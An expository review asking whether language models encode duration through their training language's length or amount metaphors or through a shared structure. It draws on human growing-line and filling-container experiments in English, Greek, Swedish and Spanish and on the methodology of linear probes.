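# Do Language Models Represent Duration According to Their Training Language or a Shared Structure?

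## What would it mean for a model's representation of duration to follow its training language?

Languages describe duration in different ways. English speakers usually describe it as a length, as in "a long night" or "a short meeting". Greek speakers more often describe it as a size or an amount, as in *megali nychta* ("big night") or *poli ora* ("much time"). In many dialects of Spanish, *mucho tiempo* ("much time") is also more natural than *largo tiempo* ("long time"). These expressions are metaphors because they describe time with words for space or quantity.

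English and Greek differ in degree in how they describe duration. In *The long and small of it*, Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues (2026) asked English speakers to compare tones and dots of unequal duration, and 85% of the answers used length words. But English also has "a lot of time", and Greek has a phrase that translates as "long time period".

Psychologists have long asked whether such habits of speech affect how people judge time, and experiments with English and Greek speakers suggest that they do. The question is purer for large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Newborn infants can tell brief durations apart before they know any language, as Casasanto and colleagues point out, but a model trained only on text learns everything about duration from sentences in some language. It might therefore have learned to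 represent duration through that language's metaphors. But Greek and English texts also describe the same facts, such as that an hour has sixty minutes, films last about two hours and wars last years. A model might have based its representation on those regularities instead, and learned the metaphors only as vocabulary.

No published study appears to have run the full test on durations with languages that differ in their metaphors. The evidence comes from studies of related questions, and applying it here requires care with terms.

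### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single digits. The splits often ignore meaning. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao) gives the example of the date 20250312, which becomes 202, 503 and 12. They also vary between models and between languages. Of the 26 test numbers in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), Meta's Llama-3 keeps 25 as single tokens, while a Mistral model splits all 26. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 keeps the German month *Oktober* whole but splits the Hausa *Oktoba* into three tokens. So a difference between two languages inside a model may come from tokenisation rather than metaphor.

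The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers that each revise it using the preceding tokens. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that several researchers have used to compare languages, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, so each hidden state is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. If the points for longer durations lie further along some direction in that space, the model represents duration along that direction.

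Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the English phrases for 1, 10 and 100 minutes gave (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The second number rises by one for every tenfold increase in duration, which is called logarithmic spacing. Now suppose the Greek phrases gave (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 2). The first number differs between the languages, but duration runs along the same direction, so a rule learned from the English points ("take the second number") also works on the Greek ones. If the Greek phrases instead gave (5, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0), they would still be evenly spaced, but the English rule would return zero for all three. Such a rule is called a probe, and a test of it on a language not used to train it is called a transfer test. A visible difference between languages is not enough to show that duration follows language. The Greek points differ from the English ones in both cases,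 but the language has changed how the model represents duration only in the second, where duration runs along a new direction.

### Duration, date and order

"The meeting lasted two hours" states a duration, "the meeting was on 3 March" a date, and "the meeting came after lunch" an order. Much of the best-known research on time in language models concerns dates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recovered the death years of historical figures, the release dates of books, songs and films, and the publication dates of headlines from the hidden states of Llama-2. *The Other Mind* (2025) deals with years, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) with the year that a model treats as the present. These studies don't bear directly on length and amount metaphors, which describe durations rather than dates.

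Some test questions mix durations with dates. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, built separate sets of sentences for dates, durations, frequencies and times of day, but their duration sentences also give a start date, as in a workshop that begins on 11 January and lasts one day. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked questions such as how many days separate 15 March from 22 June, where the answer, 99, is a duration but both inputs are dates. In Gemma 2 2B, they traced calendar position to certain layers and its conversion into elapsed days to later ones, so a probe can recover the dates without having found the duration. Cacioli's material is the best suited to studying duration alone because it states 19 durations outright, from one second to one year.

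Duration can also mean the time that a model itself takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how many seconds they would need for a task. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) asked models which of two dialogues, one much wordier than the other, would take longer to complete. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studies something closer to an internal timer, a record of how long ago an event occurred in the text. A model could do very badly at all of these and still have a well-ordered representation of how long a football match or a pregnancy lasts.

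### The rival accounts

The phrasing account attributes a model's representation of duration to the word patterns it learns to predict. In English, "long" describes ropes, roads and meetings, so a model can use fewer features by sharing some between spatial length and duration. In Greek, the same word for "big" describes a building, a pile of sand and a lengthy event, and the same word for "much" describes water and time, which favours sharing features between duration and size or amount. Casasanto and colleagues propose that, in people, each use of a metaphor activates an association between duration and one kind of spatial magnitude, and that frequent use strengthens this association and weakens the competing one. Each training sentence could adjust a model's weights in a similar way.

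*Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) applies the debate about language and thought to language models. It distinguishes the view that language determines thought, which most scholars reject, from the view that language influences it. The idea that a model's representation of duration follows its training language is most plausible as a claim about influence. On this reading, training on English inclines a model to represent duration as length and training on Greek inclines it to represent duration as amount, though either model can handle both metaphors. To be interesting, the effect must also appear when the prompt contains no metaphor, only "90 seconds", because an effect that depended on metaphors in the prompt would show only that different words have different hidden states.

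The shared-structure account relies on what texts in all languages have in common. Units convert the same way everywhere, and the same events last equally long. Cacioli adds a statistical argument that logarithmic encoding is most efficient when small magnitudes are far more common than large ones. In a count of about six million whole numbers from web pages, frequency fell off as a power law with exponent 0.77, so a number twice as large appeared a little under 60% as often. If durations show the same pattern in every language, the same statistics shape every model's representation, and "long" and "much" only label a structure that is already fixed. The count does not establish this, because it covered numbers rather than durations and the pages were overwhelmingly English.

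The two accounts could both be right, because "structure" covers both the spacing of durations among themselves and their ties to other concepts. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, argue more generally that languages can share basic meanings without sharing the relations among them. They compared 196 concepts across 81 languages, using word representations from two multilingual models, and found closer agreement for social and cultural concepts than for nature and motion. A model could space durations logarithmically in both English and Greek, yet place them nearer to length in English and nearer to amount in Greek. Measuring only the spacing would then support the shared-structure account, while measuring only the ties to other concepts would support the phrasing account.

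On a mixed account, a model's early and late layers would follow the language, and its middle layers would share a structure across languages. On this view, which *When Meanings Meet* (2026) traces to several groups of researchers, a multilingual model maps its input from the language of the prompt into a common space of concepts, works on the concepts there, and then maps the result into the output language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found roughly this pattern in models they trained on five languages in varying proportions. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also reports that sentences with the same meaning lie closest together in middle layers. The boundaries are not firm, since *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds the widely shared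 features in early to middle layers and the language-specific ones in middle to late layers.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, dispute the view that the middle of a model is free of language. They took parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French and computed the average hidden state for each language. In layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B, halfway up the model, 98 or 99% of the sentences were nearest to the average of their own language. This is a problem for that view, but much less of one for the idea that durations share a structure there, because in the two-number example the first number identified the Greek phrases without changing the spacing. Neither side of this dispute measured durations.

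Finally, the shared structure may be that of English, which dominates the training text of most models. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) distinguish a representation space centred on English (or whichever language dominated training) from a language-neutral space and from one determined by the input language. Their evidence favours the English-centred space. If duration is represented this way, a model given the Greek for "much time" would convert it to something like the English "a long time" before producing an answer. Greek and English durations would then agree because the model had assimilated Greek to English, although a language-neutral structure would produce the same agreement.

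### Three meanings of "follows language"

A model's representation of duration can follow the wording of a single phrase. Researchers can test this in English alone by comparing how the model represents the same forty minutes when they are described as "a long wait" and as "a lot of waiting".

A model's representation of duration can follow the language of the prompt, which an experimenter can test by asking one model the same question in English and in Greek. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a parallel experiment with bilingual speakers of Swedish, which describes duration as length, and Spanish, which describes it as amount. The speakers switched patterns depending on the language of the session.

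If a model's representation of duration follows its training language, two models trained on different languages would represent duration differently even when given the same prompt. The shared-structure account predicts that their representations would be similar.

| Account | Change the wording | Change the prompt language | Change the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | "A long wait" lies nearer to spatial length than "a lot of waiting" does | English prompts pull durations toward length, Greek prompts toward amount; probes transfer poorly | Even "90 seconds" lies nearer to length in an English model and nearer to amount in a Greek one |
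| Shared structure | Equal durations lie together, whatever the wording | A probe trained on English works on Greek, with no pull toward either metaphor | Models differ no more than repeated training runs on one language do |
| Mixed | Wording matters in early and late layers only | Probes transfer in middle layers and fail elsewhere | Middle layers agree across models; early and late layers differ |
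| English-centred | Phrases in any language drift toward the usual English expression | Probes transfer, but Greek durations lean toward length | The lean follows the dominant language: toward amount in a mainly Greek model |

A probe that transfers from English to Greek supports both the shared-structure account and the English-centred one, so a high transfer score does not distinguish between them. Checking whether the model's representation of duration leans toward length would help. Comparing models trained on different languages would help more, but separately trained models have no common coordinates, so a direction in one has no meaning in another until the two are aligned.

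In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether training language changes how models represent concepts other than duration. They trained 40 small models that were alike in everything but their data, some on English only and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They aligned each pair of models on 3,000 common English words, then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts, such as "wedding dress" on a scale from red to white. Adding a second language shifted the English concepts more than changing the random seed did, and on average the shift was largest in the middle layers. Two languages may well share a model's middle layers even though what those layers represent depends on the languages the model was trained on. If duration behaves the same way, the mixed account would be right about prompt language but wrong about training language.

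A model's own statements cannot show whether its representation of duration follows its training language, because its training text contains many remarks about how people conceive of time, and it can repeat them whatever its hidden states look like. Models' statements about duration are also inaccurate when checked against a clock. When Garikaparthi asked models in advance how long a task would take them, the median estimate was about six times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o.

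## How was the same question tested in people?

People's remarks about time are also poor evidence of how they represent it. Greek speakers may call a long night "big", but concluding that they think of it as big only restates how they talk. Casasanto, Boroditsky and colleagues (2004) point out in *How deep are effects of language on thought?* that much earlier work on language and thought relied on this circular reasoning. To avoid it, they needed a measure that used no words in either the stimuli or the responses.

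The researchers who tested this question in people adapted an experiment from *Do we think about time in terms of space?* (Casasanto and Boroditsky, 2003), which builds on an observation by the psychologist Jean Piaget. When Piaget asked children about two trains on parallel tracks, they often said that the train that went farther had also taken longer. Casasanto and Boroditsky found a milder form of the same error in English-speaking adults at MIT.

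### The growing-line and filling-container tasks

In the growing-line task, a person watches a line grow across a screen and disappear when it reaches its full length. If the screen shows an hourglass, the person reproduces the line's duration by clicking the mouse, waiting as long as the line lasted, and clicking again. If it shows an X, the person reproduces the line's length by clicking, moving the mouse that far, and clicking again. The two kinds of trial come in random order.

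The lines have nine durations, from 1 to 5 seconds in half-second steps, and nine lengths, from 100 to 500 pixels in 50-pixel steps. Each duration is paired with each length, making 81 different lines. Each person sees every line twice, once for each kind of judgement. The filling-container task replaces the line with a drawing of a tank that fills from the bottom. Its nine fill levels cover the same range of pixels. The person reproduces either how long the tank took to fill or how full it became.

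To measure interference, the researchers average the duration estimates for each line length and fit a straight line through the averages. Every length occurs equally often with every duration, so the true average is 3 seconds at each length. A person who ignored length would produce a slope of zero, while a positive slope means longer lines seemed to last longer. The slope is measured in milliseconds of estimated duration per pixel. Casasanto and his colleagues left out the two lowest and two highest values because people tend to respond strategically at the ends of a range. The remaining lengths run from 200 to 400 pixels, so a slope of 1 means the longest of these lines seemed to last 200 milliseconds more than the shortest.

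Crossing duration with length also addresses the objection that people might silently name each duration and then reproduce the name. Suppose an English speaker thinks "short" whenever a line lasts 2 seconds and "long" whenever it lasts 4. Lines of 200 pixels get each label as often as lines of 400 pixels do, so the labels cannot make the longer lines seem to last longer. Silent naming would therefore hide the effect the researchers were looking for, because someone who relied completely on the labels would have a slope of zero.

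### From four languages to a closer look at two

The 2004 study compared speakers of English, Indonesian, Greek and Spanish. Casasanto and colleagues counted Google hits for pairs of phrases such as "long time" and "much time" to find out which metaphor each language favours. Length metaphors were more frequent in English and Indonesian, and amount metaphors in Greek and Spanish. The choice of phrases probably exaggerated the contrast, because the English count left out "a lot of time" and the Greek phrase for "long time", *makry chroniko diastima*, is cumbersome.

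They then gave the growing-line task to 65 people and the filling-container task to 74 others. Line length strongly affected the duration estimates of English and Indonesian speakers but had only weak, non-significant effects on those of Greek and Spanish speakers. The pattern reversed in the container task.

In their 2026 study, Casasanto and colleagues returned to English and Greek and replaced the web count with a direct test of wording, in which speakers compared tones and dots. The instructions contained no length or amount metaphors in either language. Length words appeared in 85% of the English answers and 11% of the Greek ones, while words for size or amount appeared in about 1% of the English answers and 50% of the Greek ones. Another 31% of the Greek answers used a purely temporal word, comparable to "more enduring", which English speakers almost never did. Greek speakers therefore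 have a common way of comparing durations without a spatial metaphor.

The main experiment had 145 participants, each of whom did one of the two tasks. The table gives the slopes from both studies and, in brackets, the resulting shift in estimated duration over the 200 pixels analysed.

| Speakers | Effect of line length | Effect of container fill |
|---|---|---|
| English, 2004 | 1.49 (298 ms) | 0.18 (36 ms) |
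| Indonesian, 2004 | 1.40 (280 ms) | 0.13 (26 ms) |
| Greek, 2004 | 0.47 (94 ms) | 1.24 (248 ms) |
| Spanish, 2004 | 0.20 (40 ms) | 1.16 (232 ms) |
| English, 2026 | 1.56 (312 ms) | 0.54 (108 ms) |
| Greek, 2026 | 0.60 (120 ms) | 1.16 (232 ms) |

These are large effects for stimuli that lasted 3 seconds on average. In the growing-line task, English speakers' estimates rose by only about 0.7 seconds for each additional second of actual duration. Lengthening a line by 200 pixels therefore changed their estimates about as much as showing it for another 450 milliseconds.

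The difference between the two tasks depended on the speaker's language, and this interaction was significant in 2026 (p = .02). It is the result that matters for the debate about language. Both groups tracked the real durations about equally well in both tasks, so the interaction did not arise because one group was better at timing. It did not appear when people judged space, where how long a line or container stayed on the screen had no significant effect on estimates of its length or fullness in either group.

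The study has better evidence that length has an unusually strong effect on English speakers than that amount has one on Greek speakers, although the table makes the two look more even. Length affected English speakers more than amount did (p = .01), and it affected them more than it affected Greek speakers (p = .05). But the two Greek slopes, 0.60 and 1.16, did not differ significantly from each other, and the Greek slope for containers did not differ significantly from the English one.

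Lines and containers also differ in direction, because the lines grew sideways and the containers filled upwards, so Greek speakers may just be more sensitive to vertical movement. Casasanto and colleagues tested this with lines that grew upwards, and found that height affected the duration estimates of 29 English and 18 Greek speakers about equally (p = .86 for the difference). This counts against the direction explanation, which predicts a larger effect in Greek speakers. It is also a problem for the metaphor explanation, because a vertical line is still a length. If Greek speakers tie duration only weakly to length, vertical lines should have affected them less than they affected English speakers, but there was no measurable difference.

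### Do people need words during the task?

Crossing the stimuli does not rule out silent speech entirely. A person might look at a 400-pixel line, think "long" about its length, and then give a longer duration because the same English word applies to both. To test this, Casasanto and colleagues had 20 English speakers do the growing-line task while repeating an unpronounceable string of five letters aloud, which occupies inner speech. The speakers picked the right string 98% of the time on surprise memory tests, so they were evidently repeating the strings as instructed. The slope of estimated duration against line length was 2.27, or 454 milliseconds over 200 pixels. The effect was no weaker than in the earlier English speakers, whose slope was 1.56, and the difference was not significant.

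Length can therefore distort English speakers' sense of duration without inner speech. This does not show that the difference between languages would also survive without inner speech, because no Greek speakers took part and nobody did the container task. Some interference should remain in anyone who cannot use words, since monkeys and infants also associate duration with length, as Casasanto and colleagues note. A decisive experiment would test both language groups on both tasks under verbal suppression.

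Bylund and Athanasopoulos (2017) came closer to such a test in *The Whorfian time warp* and got a different result. They compared speakers of Swedish, which favours length metaphors, with speakers of Spanish. In their first experiment, 40 students in Stockholm and 40 in Madrid each did one of the two tasks, and the screen showed a symbol and a word before each trial. The word for duration trials was *tid* in Swedish and *duración* in Spanish, and neither is a spatial metaphor. Lines interfered more with the Swedish speakers' estimates, and containers interfered more with the Spanish speakers', as expected from each language's metaphors.

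The difference appeared only for durations of 2 to 4 seconds and displacements of 200 to 400 pixels, the same middle range that Casasanto and his colleagues had analysed. In a check with other participants, Bylund and Athanasopoulos found that people reproduced these durations less precisely than those at the extremes. They infer that people draw on language when their perception is uncertain. The lack of a difference at the extremes is also evidence against silent naming, since people are most likely to label those stimuli "long" or "short".

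Then they ran the experiment again with 80 new participants and removed the word from the prompt, leaving only the hourglass or the cross. The difference between Swedish and Spanish speakers disappeared, and both groups showed slightly more interference for lines than for containers.

A third experiment tested 74 people who spoke both Swedish and Spanish. Each did the same task twice, once with Swedish words in the prompts and once with Spanish ones. In the middle range, interference changed with the language of the prompt in the predicted direction, for both lines (p = .04) and containers (p = .018). Because each person was compared with themselves, differences between Swedish and Spanish culture cannot account for the change. Bylund and Athanasopoulos suggest that a single word such as *duración* activates related knowledge of the language, including its metaphors for duration, and that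 this knowledge influences the estimate.

These findings conflict with the 2026 study on an important point. Casasanto and colleagues attribute the difference between English and Greek speakers to years of using one metaphor or the other, and hold that it does not require words during the test. In *Cognitive restructuring*, a later study of bilinguals, Athanasopoulos and Bylund hold that such differences arise only when people see the word for duration in their own language. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether such differences come from the training language or the prompt language.

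The two laboratories may have shown their participants different prompts. The 2026 paper describes prompts with only icons, which would mean that a difference between languages appeared without words. But about half of its participants come from the 2004 study, which mentions only "a prompt". In 2003, when Casasanto and Boroditsky told people in advance what to judge, they put the words "space" and "time" next to the icons. If some of the later participants also saw such words, the disagreement would be smaller than it looks. A direct replication with English and Greek speakers, with and without the words, would resolve the disagreement.

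### Does experience with a metaphor cause the difference?

Experimenters can't choose who grows up speaking Greek or English, and speakers of the two languages also differ in schooling, habits and much else that might affect how they judge time. Random assignment removes this problem because it makes two groups alike on average in everything except what the experimenter changes.

Casasanto and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 90 Stanford University students to one of two kinds of training. Each student filled the gaps in 192 sentences, which took about 20 minutes. One group used "longer" and "shorter", as in "A sneeze is shorter than a vacation". The other used "more" and "less", so a sneeze was "less than a vacation", which is odd in English but resembles ordinary Greek. Half the sentences compared events and half compared physical objects. Afterwards, all the students did the filling-container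 task, which had no words in its stimuli or responses.

The slope was 1.18 after amount training, or 236 milliseconds over 200 pixels, and 0.04 after length training, or 8 milliseconds, a significant difference (p = .01). The two groups tracked the real durations equally well. The amount-trained students also did not differ significantly from the Greek speakers in the main experiment, whose slope was 1.16.

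This is the strongest evidence in the human literature that using a metaphor can change how people judge duration, though it is less certain what changed. Untrained English speakers had a slope of 0.54, so a little over half of the gap between the trained groups lies above that baseline and the rest below it. Competition between the two associations would produce this pattern, because practising one would weaken the other. But the rise after amount training was marginally significant (p = .06), and the length-trained students did not differ reliably from untrained ones. Casasanto and colleagues also warn against comparing trained with untrained people, since judging almost a hundred pairs of events might alter anyone's sense of time.

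Priming from the training sentences could also have contributed to the result. The published spatial sentences compare vessels and bodies of water, such as a thimble and a swimming pool, so students in the amount group practised "more" and "less" on containers just before they watched containers fill. They may have paid more attention to the water level for that reason. Training people only on sentences about events would separate the effect of the metaphor from this kind of priming. The experiment also didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

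Two studies of people living abroad suggest that everyday experience can work in the same way. In a pilot for the 2026 study, Casasanto and colleagues gave a version of the growing-line task to 21 native Greek speakers who were fluent in English, 11 in Greece and 10 in the United States. Line length significantly affected duration estimates in the US group (p = .03) but not in the Greece group (p = .91). Both groups received English instructions, so the language of the instructions cannot explain the difference. But the direct comparison between the groups was only marginally significant (p = .058), and the researchers did not assign participants to live in either country.

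Athanasopoulos and Bylund tested 80 native Spanish speakers living in Sweden, using Swedish prompts throughout. On average, their interference fell between that of Spanish and Swedish speakers in both tasks. The differences among the bilinguals were more informative. Line length had a larger effect on people who scored higher on a Swedish test, and container fill had a larger effect on those who had started learning Swedish later and so had spent more years with Spanish alone. They estimated that starting ten years later increased the effect of container fill by about 0.5 milliseconds per pixel, or 100 milliseconds over the usual 200 pixels.

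All the bilinguals saw the same Swedish words, so the language of the prompt cannot explain why they differed. Past experience evidently matters even when prompts are present, which fits the associative account that Casasanto and colleagues favour. The monolingual comparison groups came from the 2017 study, so this was not a new test of the basic difference between Swedish and Spanish.

### How well do the findings hold up?

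*Temporal Expressions in English and Spanish*, a study of how the two languages describe time, counts only a handful of psycholinguistic studies of the amount metaphor, and most of the samples are small. In the 2026 experiment, each Greek group had fewer than 25 people. The English container group was larger because the researchers added 53 participants to the initial 20, concerned that the weak effect of amount might be due to the small sample. In the larger group, the English slope for containers was significantly above zero, which it had not been in 2004. English speakers are therefore sensitive to amount too, but less than to length.

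The 2004 and 2026 results show the same pattern, but they come partly from the same people. Of the 145 people in the main experiment, 72 had already appeared in the 2004 paper, and Casasanto and colleagues note that the later result is not an independent replication. The close match between the English and Greek rows of the table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The best independent support comes from the Swedish and Spanish speakers, but that result depended on the word prompts.

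The older analysis was also more lenient. In 2004 the researchers averaged each group's estimates before fitting a slope to five points, which hides how much individuals vary. In 2026 they fitted a slope for each person before comparing people. This choice can affect the conclusion. *Space–time interference between the length and duration of static lines* (Bratzke and Ulrich, 2025) describes a preregistered replication of the original English experiment by Whitaker and colleagues, with the plan recorded before the data came in. The replication's results came closest to the original when the replicators averaged across participants first.

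That replication concerned a different claim, that space affects judgements of time much more than time affects judgements of space. Casasanto and Boroditsky had predicted this asymmetry because people often describe time in spatial words and seldom the reverse. A rival view, A Theory of Magnitude, holds that the mind measures space, time and number on a common scale, which suggests that space and time should each affect judgements of the other. Whitaker and colleagues did not find the asymmetry consistently. Bratzke and Ulrich found interference in both directions in three online experiments with lines that did not grow. However, their participants rated both length and duration on a scale from "very short" to "very long", so they saw a length metaphor on every trial.

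Bratzke and Ulrich also raise a problem with growing lines. If two lines grow for the same amount of time, the longer one must grow faster, and people may use speed to reconstruct duration. For example, lines of 200 and 400 pixels that both last 3 seconds grow at about 67 and 133 pixels per second. People tend to remember extreme values as closer to the average, so someone might replay the slower line in memory at 75 pixels per second and the faster one at 120. The replayed lines would take about 2.7 and 3.3 seconds, and the longer line would seem to have lasted longer even though the person never confused length with duration.

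Casasanto and Boroditsky found no effect of speed in their 2003 data after controlling for length and duration. When they used static lines, length still affected the estimates, but significantly less than with growing lines, so motion seems to account for part of the slope. Motion does not readily explain the difference between languages, because Greek and Spanish speakers watched the same moving lines and could have replayed them in the same way.

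There is also good evidence that speakers of different languages share much of the link between length and duration. *Space and time in the child's mind* reports that distance disrupts Dutch and Brazilian children's judgements of duration more than duration disrupts their judgements of distance. An earlier study found the same in Greek children. Infants can learn to associate duration with either length or size before they speak. Casasanto and colleagues accept this, and propose that language adjusts the relative strength of associations that everyone starts with. Their account is therefore consistent with a strong effect of length in Greek children. It is also hard to refute with a single group of speakers, because it allows both kinds of interference in every language and predicts only their relative size.

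Croatian is an intermediate case because it often uses both metaphors, amount somewhat more than length. For the master's thesis *The effects of spatio-temporal metaphors on the conceptualization of duration*, Bedic (2026) gave modified versions of both tasks to Croatian speakers who also knew English. With Croatian prompts, both length and amount interfered with their estimates, amount somewhat more, which matches the language. With English prompts, amount still interfered more, although the Swedish and Spanish results would predict a shift toward length. Bedic suggests that Croatian speakers already represent duration in both ways and so don't need to switch. The filling containers may also have been more distracting than the lines, in which case the match with Croatian would be a coincidence.

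The largest study gives the least support to an effect of metaphor, though its participants did not reproduce durations. *Challenging Linguistic Relativism in Numerical Cognition* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,200 speakers of four languages solved arithmetic word problems. Earlier work had found that whether people treat the numbers in a problem as quantities (a cardinal representation) or as positions in an order (an ordinal one) depends partly on the problem's subject, such as weights or durations, and affects how they solve it. If metaphors determined which representation people used, speakers of languages that describe duration as an amount should have been more likely to treat durations as quantities. Instead, problems about duration led speakers of all four languages to use ordinal representations.

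This result suggests that metaphor may not influence deliberate reasoning about durations stated in words. It does not refute the interference experiments, because people could well calculate with durations in the same way and still differ in how a growing line distorts their sense of three seconds. The input a language model usually receives is much closer to a problem stated in words than to a growing line.

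## How can a probe tell a duration from the words that express it?

Casasanto and colleagues could keep words out of their task because a growing line has a duration even if nobody describes it. A language model receives durations only as text, so researchers testing one cannot do the same. But they can choose phrases in which duration and wording vary separately, just as Casasanto and colleagues paired every duration with every line length so that neither predicted the other.

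### One duration in three wordings

"90 minutes", "an hour and a half" and "5,400 seconds" all express the same duration. "90 seconds" is a sixtieth as long, but it shares a numeral with "90 minutes" and a unit with "5,400 seconds". In base-10 logarithms of seconds, the first three expressions equal 3.73 and "90 seconds" equals 1.95, a difference of log 60, or 1.78.

If a model places durations on one scale whatever the wording, as the shared-structure account holds, the three phrases for the same duration should fall at the same point. In a simple version of the phrasing account, the hidden states depend on the words instead. Suppose the model stores the logarithm of the numeral along one direction and the logarithm of the unit's size in seconds along a perpendicular one. Then "90 minutes" lies at (1.95, 1.78), "90 seconds" at (1.95, 0), "5,400 seconds" at (3.73, 0), and "an hour and a half",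 treated as 1.5 hours, at (0.18, 3.56).

| Pair of phrases | Distance on one scale of duration | Distance if numeral and unit stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes" and "5,400 seconds" | 0 | 2.51 |
| "90 minutes" and "an hour and a half" | 0 | 2.51 |
| "an hour and a half" and "5,400 seconds" | 0 | 5.03 |
| "90 minutes" and "90 seconds" | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| "5,400 seconds" and "90 seconds" | 1.78 | 1.78 |
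| "an hour and a half" and "90 seconds" | 1.78 | 3.98 |

The most useful test is whether a model represents "90 minutes" as closer to "5,400 seconds" or to "90 seconds". If the model places durations on a single scale, "90 minutes" will coincide with "5,400 seconds", but if it represents numerals and units separately, "90 minutes" will be closer to "90 seconds". Cacioli found a pattern of this second kind with phrases such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes".

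An ordinary linear probe would miss the difference. The two coordinates of "90 minutes" add up to 3.73, the correct logarithm of its duration. Adding the coordinates also works for the other three phrases, apart from rounding, because taking logarithms turns multiplication by the unit into addition. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it could recover every duration perfectly from a model that had never combined the numeral with the unit.

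A probe that seems to detect duration might instead be detecting the numeral and the unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two lengths or masses was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m, and tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer. For one small Qwen model comparing metric lengths, two crude cues, which side had the larger numeral and which had the larger unit, explained 82% of the variation in preference. The two lengths converted to a common scale explained 69%. When the lengths were nearly equal, the figures were 76% and under 4%. The experiment did not include durations, but a phrase such as "90 minutes" also combines a numeral and a unit.

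### Fitting the probe

To train a duration probe, a researcher collects phrases whose durations are known, puts each into a few neutral sentences, and runs the sentences through the model. For each sentence *i*, the researcher records the duration *tᵢ* in seconds and the hidden state *hᵢ* at one token and one layer. The probe multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant *b*. Ridge regression chooses the weights *w* and the constant that make this quantity as small as possible:

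Σᵢ (log₁₀ *tᵢ* − *w*·*hᵢ* − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark used this method for dates and places, choosing λ by repeatedly leaving out one training example and predicting it from the others.

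Probes are usually scored by R² on phrases they were not trained on. R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. Because the probe predicts the logarithm of the duration, an error of 0.1 means being wrong by about 26%, whether the duration is a minute or a month.

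In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) probed Mistral-7B for the logarithms of plain numbers and found that the score depended heavily on the material. In artificial questions that all had the same form, R² exceeded 0.998 and the typical error was 2.3%. In scientific papers, R² was 0.51 and the typical error was about 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the papers use numbers in many different roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces.

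The choice of token matters because these models process text from left to right. The hidden state at "90" cannot reflect a unit that comes later, so researchers usually probe the last token of the expression, as Tiblias and colleagues did for durations. But that token is "minutes" in one phrase and "half" in another, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising the word. The full stop after the expression is a better choice because it is the same token in every sentence. It may also carry more information, since Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the dates of headlines more accurately from a full stop added at the end than from the last word.

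Each layer needs its own probe, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 chances of a good result by luck. Yuchi and colleagues picked the best layer on one set of held-out data and scored it on another. Similarly, a researcher testing an English probe on Greek should choose the layer using English data alone, because picking the layer where the probe works best on Greek would bias the result towards a shared structure.

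### How much do the words alone explain?

Cacioli trained a probe on 26 numbers, using hidden states with 4,096 dimensions each, and it fitted them with an R² of 1.0 at every layer. With so many weights, the probe could have fitted 26 random values just as well, so the perfect score isn't evidence about the model. The fit also doesn't determine the probe's direction, because many different sets of weights fit the same 26 points.

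Using more phrases than dimensions removes this problem. The numerals from 1 to 999 with six units give 5,994 phrases, more than the 4,096 dimensions of many mid-sized models. Repeating 26 phrases in hundreds of sentences does not help, because there are still only 26 durations. All sentences that state a given duration must also be in the same set, either training or test, or the probe can pass by memorising them.

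Another remedy is to compress the hidden states first. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reduced Llama-2-7B's hidden states from 4,096 numbers to the 300 components that varied most. R² for the death years of historical figures fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Compressing to the same size also makes it fairer to compare models whose hidden states differ in length, since R² tends to rise with the number of features.

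A probe can score highly even on held-out data by learning only coarse categories, such as the unit of time. In a set of 24 phrases that combine the numerals 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 with seconds, minutes, hours and days, the unit accounts for 91% of the variance in log duration, so a rule that recognised the unit and ignored the numeral would score 0.91. Barenholtz found an extreme case of this in the historical figures. Almost all the variance in death year lay between centuries, and within a century, no representation produced an ordering of people that correlated with the true order above 0.14.

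Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring what the words give away and subtracting it. The floor is the score of a predictor that sees only simple features of the text, such as short sequences of letters or words. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Garg then reports the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(R² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

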